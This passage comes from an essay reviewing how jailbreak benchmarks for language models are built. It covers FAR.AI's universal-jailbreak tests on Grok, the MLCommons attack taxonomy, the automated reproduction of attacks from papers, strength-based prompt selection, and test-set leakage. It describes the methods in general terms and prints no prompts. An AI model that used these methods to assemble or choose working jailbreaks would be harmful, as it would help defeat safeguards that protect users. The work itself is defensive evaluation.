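The 385 successes against Grok don't represent 385 separate weaknesses, because many of the attacks share building blocks. Timm and colleagues correct for this when they estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak. For any two attacks, they divide the number of building blocks that both contain by the number that either contains, ignoring blocks found in every attack. If *n* equally successful attacks all overlap with one another by the same amount *ρ*, their formula reduces to

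$$\text{effective number of attacks} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

This has the same form as the earlier correction for repeated answers to one seed prompt. Ten attacks count as ten if they have nothing in common, but as 1.8 if each pair has an overlap of one half.

The correction is possible only because the team labelled the parts of every attack. Without labels, a builder could notice that two prompts look alike but could not consistently measure how much they overlap. The correction assumes that shared parts mean shared weaknesses, which may be wrong when an attack's success depends entirely on a part that the other attack lacks.

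A test that finds no universal jailbreaks can still miss many. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the true share of universal jailbreaks is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But FAR.AI's building blocks allow more than 100 million valid variants, and 0.3% of those would be 300,000. This is only a rough upper limit, since the team didn't draw every variant with equal probability. The expert's 500 failures make a large number less likely.

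The 75% threshold may also be stricter than it looks, because FAR.AI's judge missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks in validation tests. If it missed the same share in the main experiment, an attack would have had to succeed on about 98% of requests to reach a measured rate of 75%. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks.

### The comparison still to be made

FAR.AI's experiment compared two ways of choosing attacks within one classification. Both pools used the same building blocks and covered all 23 core strategies, so neither resembles an ad hoc suite. None of the benchmark studies discussed above directly compares taxonomy-guided selection with ad hoc selection. The change from version 0.5 to version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark can't serve as this comparison, because the systems, seed prompts and judge changed too.

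A fair test would give two teams the same published papers and the same number of attacks to choose. One team would choose by category, and the other would use its usual methods, such as citations and available code. Both suites would then be run on the same systems, with the same requests, judge and number of tries. The better suite would be the one whose scores more accurately predicted how the systems fared against a third set of attacks, published after the teams had finished.

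Until somebody runs such a test, the main argument for a taxonomy is that it reveals problems such as missing categories and overlapping attacks. Nobody yet knows whether scores from a taxonomy-based benchmark also predict future failures better.

### New attacks and old categories

An open collection can include a new attack on the day it appears, but a taxonomy-guided benchmark can include it only after someone has assigned it to a category. Changing the categories makes old and new results harder to compare.

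A variation on a known attack should cause little trouble, because it fits an existing category. The delay matters most for new kinds of attack. Maple and colleagues add new branches on trial, which keeps the tree from growing with every odd prompt. But the first attack of a new kind may then have no settled place in the tree when developers are least prepared for it.

The rule for admitting suddenly prominent attacks helps with only part of this problem, because the signals it relies on, such as press coverage, all measure fame. A powerful attack that few people have noticed would have to wait for the next literature search. Developers will probably have heard of a famous attack and started to block it. MLCommons records attacks admitted under this rule separately from those found in the literature search, so readers of the taxonomy can still tell how the main evidence was collected.

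Success on a few reference models would be a useful additional signal. MLCommons could put a successful attack in a provisional category and report its results outside the main score. If more attacks of the same kind appeared, the category could become permanent.

Builders also need to keep scores comparable over time. If an attack with a 90% success rate joined the eight in the first example, the average would rise from 18% to 26% even if the system had not changed. Publishing the score with and without the new attack for one release would let readers distinguish the effect of the added attack from a change in the system.

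### Turning papers into runnable attacks

Much of the delay comes from programming, because somebody has to read each paper, write or adapt the code and check that the attack still works. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) automates most of this. One AI agent plans the implementation from the paper, a second writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan. The system then runs the attack under the paper's own test conditions and compares the success rates.

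Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks this way, including eight from papers without official code, in an average of 28 minutes each. At that speed, a builder could implement one attack for each of the seventeen MLCommons leaves in about eight hours, if every leaf had a suitable paper. Version 1.0 had only twelve attacks.

The reproduced success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but this average makes the match look closer than it was. Individual results ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high, with a typical gap of 5.7 points. The procedure also favours high results, because the system revises the code when an attack scores more than ten points below its paper but not when it scores too high. It keeps the revised version only if it does at least as well.

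A close match to the published rate doesn't prove that an attack is effective, either, because the paper may have used a lenient judge. Fang and colleagues deal with this by rerunning all 30 attacks on ten models with the same judge and the same set of requests, so their results, unlike the published rates, can be compared with one another.

The system doesn't determine which attacks a benchmark needs. Fang and colleagues accepted only papers that reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, which excludes any attack tested solely on other requests. They label how an attacker searches for a prompt separately from how the prompt disguises or presents the request, which avoids MLCommons's difficulty with attacks found by automated search. But they don't use these labels to choose which attacks to include. A benchmark builder could combine the two approaches by using a taxonomy to identify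 empty categories and software like this to fill them quickly.

### Choosing prompts by measured effect

Another approach is to generate many jailbreak prompts and keep those that work. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) applied several published attacks to 200 requests from HarmBench, using four small open models to develop and test the prompts. They then used each of several rules to choose 500 prompts, which they ran on ten other models.

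The table shows their results for single-message attacks. Ten models make 45 pairs. The third column shows how many of those pairs had 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap, meaning that the benchmark clearly distinguished the two models.

| Rule for choosing 500 prompts | Average attack success rate | Pairs of models clearly told apart | Share of the 200 requests included |
|---|---|---|---|
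| At random | 53.1% | 39 of 45 | 95% |
| Those that worked on the most development models | 81.8% | 32 of 45 | 77.5% |
| The best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 38 of 45 | 100% |
| The best prompt for each request, then the strongest of the rest | 80.3% | 34 of 45 | 100% |

Choosing only the strongest prompts, to test the worst case, raised the success rate by almost 29 points. But it made the benchmark worse at comparing models, because scores bunch together near the top when most prompts work on most models. It also removed 45 of the 200 requests.

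Taking the best prompts for each request in turn produced a selection 8.5 points weaker than the strongest one, but it kept every request and distinguished almost as many pairs as random choice did. This quota gave a builder most of the benefits of balance without filling the suite with failed attacks.

However, Zhang and colleagues balanced the requests, not the attacks. None of their rules prevents one attack method from supplying most of the prompts, and they used only methods that produce readable text, which would exclude most ciphers. SALAD-Bench, which kept the 5,000 most effective prompts, had a similar problem. A builder could solve it by applying the same quota to attack categories and taking the strongest prompts within each. FAR.AI's expert pool used a similar approach, with an equal share for each core strategy and expert judgment within each share.

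Prompts selected by testing them on a few models might work unusually well against related models. Zhang and colleagues checked this by removing all the Llama models from development, and then the Gemma model. The success rates on the four related models they tested changed by at most 1.6 points. The bias seems to have been small here, though MLCommons' rule against testing models used to make the attacks is still a sensible precaution.

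The method's greatest advantage may be that builders can repeat it. When the team made a new benchmark without any of the original prompts, its ranking of the ten models differed from the original's on only four of the 45 pairs. If prompts leak, builders can replace them with new ones without greatly changing the results. Zhang and colleagues warn that their benchmark doesn't replace red-teaming, which can look for weaknesses that no existing attack exploits.

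### Why public test sets wear out

Once a suite is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. The benefit of such training can be narrow. The HarmBench team's model, for example, resisted GCG far better than it resisted other attacks.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined how well 26 AI benchmarks guard against this and other problems. It listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users, along with 196 precautions. Each failure has a severity and a likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for precautions that reduce either. For example, a developer who can run a test without limit can tune a system to it. The researchers gave this failure a severity of 0.8 and initially assumed it was certain to happen. They judged that AILuminate's restrictions on testing cut the likelihood by 70%, so the benchmark earned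 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 points.

One of their five scores, longevity, measures protection against problems that grow over time. AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 and a private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI scored 52. No other benchmark scored above 28, and half scored 5 or less. McGregor and colleagues think the low scores reflect the aims of academic researchers, who publish their data so that others can repeat the work.

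These scores measure precautions, and there is little evidence yet that the precautions work. The team compared how quickly AI systems improved on seven benchmarks. Progress was slowest on the private ARC-AGI test, but the team considers seven benchmarks far too few to draw conclusions. The scoring also takes judgment. When five reviewers separately assessed the same benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. Some of the authors had helped to build AILuminate, which scored highest. The 26 benchmarks don't include HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT.

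The general argument for hidden test sets is still convincing, because a developer can't train on prompts that nobody outside the benchmark has seen. But secrecy solves only that problem, and AILuminate's lowest score, 51, was for comprehensiveness.

Builders can also replace prompts regularly. MLCommons (2026) describes a system for doing this with its safety prompts. When retiring prompts leaves too few tests for a hazard or a gap at some level of difficulty, the next batch is specified to fill it. An attack taxonomy could guide the replacement of jailbreaks in the same way. If an encoding attack leaked, the builder would know to look for another from the same leaf of the taxonomy. The builder of an ad hoc suite has no such guide, and each replacement may change what the suite measures.

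MLCommons plans to let more people write prompts, including volunteers from member organisations and members of the public whose identity it has checked. This should make the prompts more varied, but more people will also have seen part of the test.

### A coverage claim that outsiders can't check

MLCommons publishes its attack taxonomy, but for version 1.0 it withholds the attacks' names, the prompts they produced, the code, and the record of which attack it applied to which request. It publishes the judge's grading rules and error rates but not the models or instructions inside the judge, because developers could otherwise tune their systems to score well with it.

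In the version 1.0 paper, Maple and colleagues give two reasons for not publishing detailed prompts. The prompts could help people misuse AI systems, particularly open-weight models, which nobody can fix once copies are in circulation. Developers could also use them to prepare for the test. Because MLCommons can't take back what it has published, the team judged each release by the worst harm it could realistically cause.

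This policy means the public can't verify what version 1.0 covers, even though it has a taxonomy. In the methodology paper, Maple and colleagues criticised benchmarks without a taxonomy partly for the same problem, that outside auditors couldn't verify their coverage. Despite the doubts about labelling, readers have to trust that the attacks cover all eight categories, that each is in the right one and that none is a copy of another under a different name.

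MLCommons keeps the complete records for authorised auditors and researchers to examine under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues report one such review so far, in which a member organisation examined how the team had implemented the attacks. They don't say whether the reviewer also checked the labels, and a member is less independent than an outside auditor.

Several measures would make the claim easier to check without releasing any prompts:

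- **Publish the number of attacks in each leaf.** This would replace the present range of 8 to 12 covered leaves with an exact figure. It might help developers guess an attack in a leaf with few known examples, but would reveal little about the rest.
- **Have outsiders label the attacks.** Two or more people from outside MLCommons could classify the attacks under a confidentiality agreement, and MLCommons could publish how often they agreed.
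- **Release retired attacks.** Once an attack leaves the benchmark, its name and category could become public. Readers could then check past coverage claims, which would give them some reason to trust or doubt the current ones.

FAR.AI discloses more to the companies it tests. Timm and colleagues gave the developers an unredacted report before publication, and they offer it to governments, AI safety institutes and established security researchers on request. Developers can use the report to repair the weaknesses, but also to prepare for the next round. This is easier for FAR.AI to accept than for MLCommons because FAR.AI's test is a minimum standard. FAR.AI wants developers to defend against these building blocks, and it can draw new combinations from the same very large pool each time.

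Secrecy also limits which systems a benchmark can test. This is one reason version 1.0 covers only open-weight models, whereas FAR.AI tested closed models from four leading companies. The MLCommons results therefore give no information to a buyer choosing between those closed models, however well the hidden attacks cover the taxonomy.
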